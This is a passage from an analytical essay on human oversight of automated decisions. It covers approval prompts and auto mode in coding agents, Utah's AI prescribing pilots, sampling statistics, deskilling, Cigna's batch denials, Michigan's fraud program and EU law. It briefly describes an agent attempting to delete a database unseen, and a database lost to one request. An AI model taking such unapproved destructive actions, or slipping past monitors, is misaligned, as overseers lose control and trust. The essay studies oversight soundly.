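| Consultant | Comments on the plan and the findings, and can pause the agent but not take over | Advice on the questions, and some vetting |
| Approver | Supplies passwords and signs off on the kinds of action she listed in advance | Vetting of selected actions |
| Observer | Reads the activity log and can switch the agent off | Observing |

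Feng and colleagues use "operator" only for a user who directs all the work. In the broader sense of the person around the AI, the user is the operator in every row.

The roles only partly match the steps. When a person approves every case, she is an operator, because the agent's suggestions take effect only after she approves them. Approval by category and referral make her an approver, and sampling and alarms make her an observer. The collaborator and the consultant match no step, since they differ from the operator mainly in how much of the planning and the work they hand over. The engineer, for example, could let an agent write the whole plan and still approve each command.

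*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces scales like this back to ten levels that Sheridan and Verplank defined for controlling undersea equipment remotely. The framework rates the risk of agents that organisations build for themselves and uses the five roles to describe how independent an agent is.

Feng and colleagues treat the user's role as the developer's choice, separate from the agent's capability, so even a very capable agent can ask before every action. They also warn against overstating the difference between neighbouring levels. An agent that can earn money without help carries similar risks to one that needs only a click of approval to do so.

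One proposal for finding out how much help an agent needs is to test it first with nobody available. If it fails to reach a set score, a person starts approving or rejecting its actions, then gives advice, and so on until it passes. This finds the smallest human role that gets the task done. If the score leaves out side effects, preventing harm may require a larger role.

### How vetting shrank in coding tools

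In about eighteen months, Claude Code went from prompting users about individual actions to having software approve most of them. Users were accepting 93% of approval prompts when Anthropic introduced auto mode, and 97% by August 2026.

In June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of active command-line users had also written a standing rule that let some commands run without asking them first. The share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

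Most of these rules were very broad. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any command and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly the same thing. If both figures are shares of all users, only about 3% of the people with a standing rule kept it narrow. Approval by category can therefore come close to having no checks, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with none.

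Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of them. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%.

Growing trust probably explains some of the rise, but Claude Code started everyone on manual approval, so some people may have taken a while to find the setting they wanted. The heaviest users may also have been different from the start. The data cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the study five months later, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then had averaged about five a day.

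On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on most subscriptions, except where users or their administrators had already chosen another setting. In October it announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps. The change meant less human vetting for users who had carefully read every command, but more vetting for users with a blanket rule allowing Python commands, because auto mode ignores such rules. The software company Gusto adopted auto mode because tired engineers were moving towards bypassing the checks entirely.

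Few of the exceptions reach a person, since manual approval returns only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. If the software blocked 0.4% of harmless actions, independently of each other, this would almost never happen by accident:

```
three false alarms in a row:     0.004^3 ≈ 1 in 16 million
actions before 20 false alarms:  20 / 0.004 = 5,000 on average
```

Real blocks come in clusters, since an agent that can't get past one obstacle may try several similar commands. A return to manual approval therefore mostly means that the agent is stuck or keeps trying something it shouldn't. But if the agent tries once to delete a database and then finds a harmless route, the engineer may never hear about the attempt. When nobody is present to approve actions, Anthropic has the software end the run instead of returning to manual approval.

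### A planned reduction in Utah

Claude Code's users mostly loosened their own checks when they felt like it. In Utah, a company and the state settled the steps before the first patient arrived. Nolla Health's app prescribes topical treatments, such as creams, to adults with acne, though not for severe cases. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages:

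1. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before the patient gets it.
2. In a stage that covers 500 patients, the software issues prescriptions by itself, and a physician reviews them afterwards, every day.
3. From then on, a physician checks a sample every week.

Throughout, the software can choose only from treatments on a preapproved list. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) binds Nolla to its safety protocol for twelve months, and all parties must agree in writing to any change. Nolla therefore needs the state's signature to stop vetting, while the engineer only has to change a setting.

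There is also a commercial reason to reduce the physician's role. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) gives a starting price of $4.99 a month. If a physician costs $100 an hour, three minutes of reading uses up the monthly fee.

Nolla says that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the software's recommendations in real cases. The percentage doesn't show how serious the disagreements were. A disagreement could be a reasonable difference over which cream to prescribe, or it could involve a clear error, such as a prescription that ignores an allergy.

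An earlier Utah pilot, in which software from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions, has a longer first stage. According to the law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a physician has to check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, after which about 10% get a random check. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports that after about three months a licensed practitioner was still authorising every request. The office had heard of no serious safety incidents, and cases where the software and clinicians disagreed carried at most a "minor-to-moderate risk".

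Even so, the state's medical licensing board called for the pilot's immediate suspension in April 2026, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, objected in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) that human review under such plans becomes episodic instead of continuous. That accurately describes sampling, but whether it is a serious fault depends on what an occasional check can detect.

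### What a sample can find

Let p be the share of cases with an error and n the number of cases that a reviewer checks. If the errors are independent and she recognises every one she sees, then:

```
chance that she finds no error = (1 − p)^n

for p = 0.01 and n = 50:  0.99^50 ≈ 0.61
```

At a 1% error rate, a check of 50 cases therefore misses every error about 60% of the time. Larger checks do better, but rare errors are hard to find at any of the sizes in the Utah pilots:

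| Cases checked | 5% of cases wrong | 1% wrong | 0.1% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 8% | 61% | 95% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 37% | 90% |
| 250 | Almost never | 8% | 78% |
| 500 | Almost never | 0.7% | 61% |

The percentages are the chances of finding no errors. If Nolla's software were wrong 1% of the time, the physician would have a 37% chance of approving the first 100 patients without finding an error. She would almost certainly find one among the next 500. An error that affects one patient in a thousand could easily go undetected in both stages and then appear only occasionally in the weekly samples.

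Suppose the app later issues 1,000 prescriptions a week, 1% of them wrong, and the physician checks 50. If she recognises every error she looks at, she finds her first after two and a half weeks on average, when about 25 patients have received a wrong prescription, and she has a 61% chance of finding none in a given week. If she recognises only half, that chance rises to 78%. The share of errors she recognises therefore still matters, even though she now checks prescriptions after they are issued.

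A week without errors is also poor evidence that nothing has changed. If an update tripled the error rate to 3%, the physician would still find no errors in 22% of weeks. Combining several weeks would give her better evidence, because in 300 cases she can expect about three errors at the old rate and nine at the new one.

She could also choose which cases to check. Suppose 80% of the errors fall among the fifth of patients with the most complicated histories. The error rate in that group is 4%, so a sample of 50 cases from it would contain no errors only 13% of the time. This depends on knowing where the errors are, and a reviewer who looks only there will miss a new problem among the simple cases, so she needs some random checks as well.

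Reviewing a sample of an AI's decisions after the fact works better when mistakes can be corrected. A patient given the wrong acne cream can usually stop using it, and a reviewer who finds a pattern of errors can protect later patients. PocketOS lost its database to a single request, so even a perfect review afterward could have explained the loss but not prevented it.

### Less practice and harder cases

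The calculations treat the reviewer's skill as fixed. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation itself reduces an operator's skill. Designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the rest to operators, including taking over when the machine fails. Taking over requires more skill than the routine work did, but operators no longer do the routine work that kept them in practice. They also have to watch for long periods in which nothing happens, which people do badly.

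Suppose the engineer used to diagnose 200 slow queries a year, and an agent now handles 195 of them. She now diagnoses only the five the agent couldn't solve, so she faces the hardest cases after losing nearly all the practice she got from the others.

Bainbridge also noticed that the first people to supervise an automated plant had usually run it by hand, but their successors would not have that experience. Mitchell and colleagues worry that someone who uses an AI agent while learning a job may likewise never develop the judgment needed to oversee it. They add that even experts rely too much on agents when working slightly outside their own field, such as an experienced programmer using an unfamiliar language.

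Some of the recent evidence is thin. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study in which people who wrote essays with a language model showed weaker brain connectivity, but writing an essay is very different from noticing a dangerous command. Developers' accounts of losing touch with their code are more relevant, but developers who feel this are more likely to write about it.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues, tested skill more directly. It compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI, before and after four Polish centres introduced AI to help them spot adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before the introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so a change in the patients or the workload could account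 for part of the drop, but Bainbridge's argument implies a change in this direction.

One objection is that people will adapt, as they learned how far to trust search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, while the user of an agent has to authorise one action in the middle of a long plan already under way. This difference shows that adapting will be harder, but not that people won't adapt. They also reply that agents are changing faster than people can learn their weaknesses, so an engineer who has learned which mistakes a model makes may get a new model the next month.

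Mitchell and colleagues accept that better explanations and records help, but these don't solve the problem because the user still has to read them critically, which is one of the abilities at risk. For example, a clearer log doesn't help an engineer who no longer remembers what a healthy database looks like.

Their most direct remedy is regular work without the AI, which needn't take long. If a repair takes the engineer an hour by hand and five minutes with the agent, doing 10 of the 200 repairs herself adds about nine hours a year. They also suggest rotating people between assisted and unassisted work, enforcing breaks, and checking whether review times fall while approval rates stay the same. Tracking review times is a form of workplace surveillance, and an employer could use the data against the people it was supposed to help. A reviewer who knows she is being timed can also keep a review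 open longer without checking the work more carefully.

### From approving to monitoring

Anthropic takes a more favourable view of its data on experienced users, who approved fewer individual actions but interrupted Claude more often. People with around 10 sessions interrupted it in 5% of turns, compared with around 9% for more experienced users. A turn is the stretch of work between a user's message and Claude's next stop. Anthropic concludes that experienced users had moved from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. It therefore advises governments not to require a person to approve every action.

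A user who stops approving each command may not lose much, since the testers in Anthropic's later experiment stopped so few dangerous ones. Someone who watches an agent work also sees how its steps fit together, which is hard to do from a series of separate prompts. The most common reason for an interruption, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, and this is the kind of knowledge that makes a human useful.

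But the change is modest. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* summarised the same result by saying that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Some interruptions also have little to do with safety. In 17% of cases, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to carry on alone.

The two trends are averages across users with similar experience, so they don't show that the people who let everything run are also the ones who interrupt. Some experienced users may watch closely while others leave the AI to work unattended.

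A higher rate of interruptions can also go with worse supervision. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which would need more human input anyway. With invented numbers:

| | Turns that go wrong, out of 100 | Turns the user interrupts in time | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| New user, easy tasks | 6 | 5 | 83% |
| Experienced user, hard tasks | 18 | 9 | 50% |

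Here the experienced user interrupts almost twice as often and misses nine times as many problems. Among Anthropic's own staff, by contrast, human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. They probably intervened less because Claude needed less help. The number of interruptions is therefore a poor measure of the quality of supervision unless somebody also counts how often one was needed.

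Human involvement seems to fall as tasks get harder. Anthropic examined individual actions by agents its customers had built and found some human involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Both figures are upper limits, because the model that classified the actions sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. Claude partly compensates by stopping to ask questions. On the most complex tasks in Claude Code, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. But the agent is then deciding when the engineer should pay attention, and Anthropic accepts that the agent may not choose the right moments.

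Monitoring also requires someone to be there. The typical turn in Claude Code is short enough to watch, at about 45 seconds. But by January 2026 the longest 0.1% of turns lasted more than 45 minutes, and few people will watch for that long. Anthropic adds that programmers can test and compare their results before release, so the move from approving to monitoring may be slower or look different in fields where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it.

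Experienced programmers may well supervise better than beginners, but the data can't separate the effect of better supervision from the effects of harder tasks and growing trust. A more direct test would be to give new and experienced users the same work, make the agent start doing something harmful partway through, and count how many in each group stop it in time.

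## When a person signs off without deciding

If an engineer approves every command a chatbot proposes, the log still lists her as the approver, although the same commands would have run without her. Sotala and Yampolskiy described this outcome under the heading "Oracles will become authorities". They wrote that people who are technically in the loop may lack the time, opportunity, motivation, intelligence or confidence to verify an oracle's advice.

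Their example, which they credit to Friedman, is APACHE, an expert system that gives doctors medical advice. The prediction is that as doctors come to trust APACHE, acting on its recommendations automatically may become common practice, and any one doctor will find them harder to challenge. APACHE could then dictate clinical decisions without anyone choosing to give it that power.

Fear of blame also encourages people to follow the system. Sotala and Yampolskiy cite Nick Bostrom's point that bureaucrats often follow procedure to the letter so that nobody can blame them for the result, and they add that following an AI would be an even better way to avoid blame. Suppose a clerk thinks the system's answer is wrong with probability p, and cares only about blame:

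```
she overrides if  p × (blame for a wrong approval)
                  > (1 − p) × (blame for a wrong override)
```

Suppose an operator wants to minimize the blame she can expect, and would be blamed four times as much for a wrong override as for a wrong approval. She will override an answer only if she thinks it is more than 80% likely to be wrong, so she will approve one that she thinks is 75% likely to be wrong.

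### Insurance claims in batches

In many American states, an insurer's doctors must review a claim before the company rejects it on medical grounds. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna, one of the country's largest health insurers, used a system called PXDX to compare the diagnosis on each claim with a list of tests and treatments the company accepted for it. When they didn't match, a company doctor signed the denial. "We literally click and submit," one former Cigna doctor said. The doctors signed denials in batches, without opening the patients' files.

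Internal records showed more than 300,000 denials in two months of 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each:

```
300,000 × 1.2 seconds = 360,000 seconds = 100 hours
```

One doctor denied 121,000 claims in January and February. Even if she had spent eight hours a day on them for 40 working days, she would have had less than ten seconds for each. Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard of how fast they cleared these cases.

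Cigna told the reporters it was "incorrect" that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. Becker's *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report ‘riddled with factual errors’* covers Cigna's later response. According to an interview on the broadcaster OPB, the company also says the system pays claims quickly and leaves doctors more time for complex reviews. Both could be true, because PXDX automatically approves claims that match the list, but neither shows that anyone considered the claims it marked for denial.

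The number of wrong denials is unknown. A letter from Congress to Cigna, which ProPublica also reported, mentioned that about 80% of one group of denials were reversed. Those were denials of prior authorisation (approval before treatment), so the figure is only weak evidence about PXDX.

The doctors performed only part of one of the operator's four roles, acting on answers, because their signature turned a mismatch into a denial. They were nominally responsible for vetting too, but they had no file to check.

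Cigna could reply that people had done the vetting in advance. A former paediatrician and his team wrote the list, and Li and colleagues accept that human judgment can enter a system when people design it instead of each time it runs. But a list can't account for what its writers didn't foresee. Nick van Terheyden's doctor suspected a vitamin D deficiency and ordered a $350 blood test, which confirmed it. Cigna refused to pay. A second Cigna doctor reviewed the case and upheld the denial because the patient had no earlier record of the deficiency the test was meant to detect. An outside reviewer overturned the decision seven months after the test. The second doctor's mistake shows that spending more time on a file doesn't guarantee a better answer.

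### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan's records allow a rough comparison between findings with and without a human. From October 2013 to August 2015, the state's unemployment agency used a computer program to identify people who had claimed benefits fraudulently and to assess penalties. Sometimes the program made the finding alone, and sometimes it referred the case to an investigator. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results of a later check of 62,784 findings that nobody had appealed:

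| Who made the original finding | Findings | Reversed on review |
|---|---|---|
| The program alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| The program, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The better-known figure of 93%, which appears in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016), comes from an earlier review of some of the cases.

The table can't establish whether investigators caused the apparent halving of the error rate, because it counts only findings that led to a penalty and omits any flags they dismissed. Suppose that, before review, 85 in every 100 referred flags were wrong, as in the other cases, and the investigators confirmed all 15 correct ones. They would have had to dismiss 73 of the 85 wrong ones to reach an error rate of 44%, which would be impressive work. Or the program may have referred stronger cases, and the investigators may have confirmed every one of them.

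The reasons for the reversals are more revealing. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) covers the first 14,454 cases with some staff involvement, of which the agency reversed 6,872. In 72% of those reversals, it had originally averaged a person's wages over a whole quarter. For a worker who lost her job after four weeks, this could happen:

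```
earned:     4 weeks × $1,300 = $5,200, then 9 weeks without work
averaged:   $5,200 / 13 weeks = $400 a week
reported:   $0 in each of the 9 weeks she claimed benefits
```

The averaged figures make it look as if she hid $400 a week. Staff were responsible for checking the finding and could have rejected it, but they didn't have the week-by-week wage records they needed to see the mistake. The agency says these records are often difficult to get from employers. Averaging alone accounts for reversals in about a third of the staff-handled cases in that batch.

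A reversal doesn't always mean the original finding was false. The agency dropped averaged cases when employers failed to supply weekly figures. In most reversals across the full review, people had received money they weren't entitled to but hadn't intended fraud. Intent is hard to judge from a wage record, which is a good reason to have a person ask the claimant. New information from claimants whom staff contacted during the review led to 15% of the reversals in the first batch.

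The agency ended automatic findings in August 2015. The following May, Michigan Public (2016) reported that many people involved doubted the state's claim that a human was reviewing the flags. The Associated Press (2017) described a new state law that forbids fraud findings without human verification. Such a law does little to ensure real review unless it defines verification, because a click could otherwise qualify.

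### When a score is itself the decision

The GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions "based solely on automated processing". In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice ruled out one way a company might try to avoid this restriction by having someone else take the final step.

A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German company that scores how likely people are to repay. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her. It told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said that its clients made the actual decisions.

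The court applied three conditions:

1. There has to be a decision. The court read the word broadly enough to include the calculation of a score.
2. The decision has to rest solely on automated processing, which nobody disputed in the case of the score.
3. It has to have legal effects on the person or affect her similarly significantly. Here the court relied on the German court's finding that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

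If a lender draws strongly on a score, producing the score is itself an automated decision. The GDPR prohibits such decisions unless a contract requires them, a law with suitable safeguards authorises them, or the person explicitly consents.

The CJEU also said that the opposite reading would leave a gap. The applicant couldn't demand an explanation from SCHUFA, because SCHUFA wouldn't have made a decision, and the bank couldn't give her one because it generally doesn't know how SCHUFA produced the score.

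As Verfassungsblog (2023) notes, the outcome rests on a factual finding about what banks do with the scores. The test is therefore hard to evade by having an employee sign off on each decision, but it doesn't distinguish careless banks from careful ones. Refusal rates would be the same whether staff refused every low scorer without looking or studied each application and found that the score was nearly always right. A bank could check which was happening by giving its staff old applications with some of the scores altered. If their refusals follow the altered scores, their review adds nothing to the scoring.

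### Article 14 and its timetable

The EU's AI Act regulates how companies build high-risk systems, so that people are able to oversee them. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people assigned to oversight must be in a position to:

- understand the system's limits and notice when it malfunctions;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse it;
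- stop the system.

Remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, has a stricter rule. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The requirement doesn't apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum if it is disproportionate under EU or national law, although a false match there can lead to arrest or deportation.

These duties don't apply yet. They were due to apply in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which came into force in July 2026, postponed them after delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. The law firm Cuatrecasas and the Slovenian regulator AKOS both give the new date as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include credit scoring and decisions on public benefits.

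Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee a system, but it sets no minimum for the time they spend on each case or the share of errors they catch. If a provider added an override button and a warning about automation bias to a screen like Cigna's, a doctor could still clear 50 denials at a time. A regulator might object, because the article's first paragraph requires that people be able to oversee systems "effectively". Enforcement hasn't begun, so it isn't yet clear how strictly regulators will interpret that word.

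### Cover for the system and blame for the person

Ben Green doubts that rules of this kind work. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies and found that they assume people can oversee algorithms, while the evidence suggests that people mostly can't. As a result, he argues, the promise of human oversight gives agencies a false sense of security about adopting faulty algorithms, and lets agencies and their suppliers avoid responsibility for the harm.

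Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that its form of oversight works, before adopting one. The public would then review and approve the agency's case. Michigan's figures are consistent with his proposal, even if the investigators did help. With a trial of a few hundred cases, the agency could have discovered the averaging problem before it penalised anyone.

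In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when a highly automated system fails, the nearest human operator can take the blame despite having had little control over the failure. She draws on cases such as the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the crash of Air France Flight 447. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the driver, and the operator similarly absorbs blame, which protects the reputation of the technology.

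The Cigna case fits her account only at first. The denial letter carried a doctor's signature, and van Terheyden suspected the doctor had been careless with his claim. But the later lawsuit and letter from Congress targeted the company. In Michigan, where often no individual had made the finding, claimants sued the agency, and the state reassigned the agency's director.

The same person can fit both Elish's account of an operator who gets the blame and Bostrom's account of a bureaucrat who avoids it by following the rules. Following the system is safer for her on an ordinary day, because few people notice one wrong approval among thousands. But if the errors later become a scandal, she may be blamed for all of them because her name is on each approval.

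### What a signature preserves

Even a minimal human role might be worth keeping if it leaves someone accountable, gives people a decision to appeal against, and provides a point where the process can stop.

An organization seems to be accountable for a program's output even when no person has approved it. Li and colleagues describe the case of Air Canada, whose chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a discounted fare after his trip. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, but the tribunal rejected this, although no employee had signed off on the answer. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency likewise had to answer for fraud findings that its program had made alone. Its *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017) announced the settlement of a federal lawsuit, and by August 2017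 the agency was refunding more than $20.8 million.

Appeals did little in either case. Michigan resolved 4,955 of the fraud cases through appeals, about 7% of the total. The later review reversed about 44,000, or 70%, of the findings that nobody appealed. Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal a PXDX denial. A right to appeal corrects errors only if people use it, and many won't spend months disputing a few hundred dollars.

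The best argument for sign-off is that it can act as a brake, and Cigna's own figures support it. An ordinary denial, with a nurse's screening and a doctor's review, could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna simply paid many small claims. In 2014 it considered adding a nerve test to the PXDX list. It expected to deny about 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million:

```
$2,400,000 / 17,800 ≈ $135 saved per denied claim
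```

If a real review cost $200, Cigna would have lost $65 on every denial. The duty to review had protected patients because reviews were expensive, and that protection disappeared when a click replaced the review. Some of the tests Cigna used to pay for were probably unnecessary, and the former executive who designed PXDX argues that everyone gains when insurers stop paying for those. Still, regulators could enforce the legal duty to review. Maryland's insurance regulator told ProPublica that a doctor who rubber-stamped the software's output would have difficulty complying with state law.

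### Signs that the role is real

An outsider can't see whether a reviewer is thinking, but can measure several things that depend on it:

| Sign | Compare it with | Cause for concern |
|---|---|---|
| Time per case | The time it takes to read the file | 1.2 seconds for a medical claim |
| Rate of overrides | The system's own error rate | Far fewer overrides than errors |
| Planted errors | The share that a careful expert catches | The reviewer approves most of them |
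| Power to halt | How quickly harm spreads | She can refuse one case but can't suspend the rule behind it |

A time of one second rules out a real review, but a long time doesn't prove that there was one.

The rate of overrides, like the rate of rejected prompts in coding tools, means little without the system's error rate. With an estimate of that error rate, the overrides set a ceiling on what the reviewer can be catching:

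```
catch rate ≤ rate of overrides / error rate of the system

0.1% overridden, 2% wrong:  catch rate ≤ 0.1 / 2 = 5%
```

The error rate has to come from somewhere else, such as a second team that decides a random sample of cases without seeing the system's answer.

Planting errors directly measures what share of errors reviewers catch, provided the planted errors resemble the real ones. A test for Michigan's investigators would have needed files with averaged wages, because a file with the wrong name on it tests only whether the investigator is paying attention. If good investigators had also missed the averaged wages, the agency would have learned that the files lacked the evidence needed to spot them, and that replacing the investigators wouldn't help.

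The power to halt is easy to grant on paper, so it needs testing too. The organisation can ask a reviewer, without warning, to suspend one of the system's rules, and time how long it takes. It can also check whether anyone has ever suspended a rule and what happened to them afterwards. A doctor who saw that the rule on vitamin D tests made no sense would have needed to stop it for every patient, and each hour she spent arguing for that would have lowered her monthly scorecard figures.
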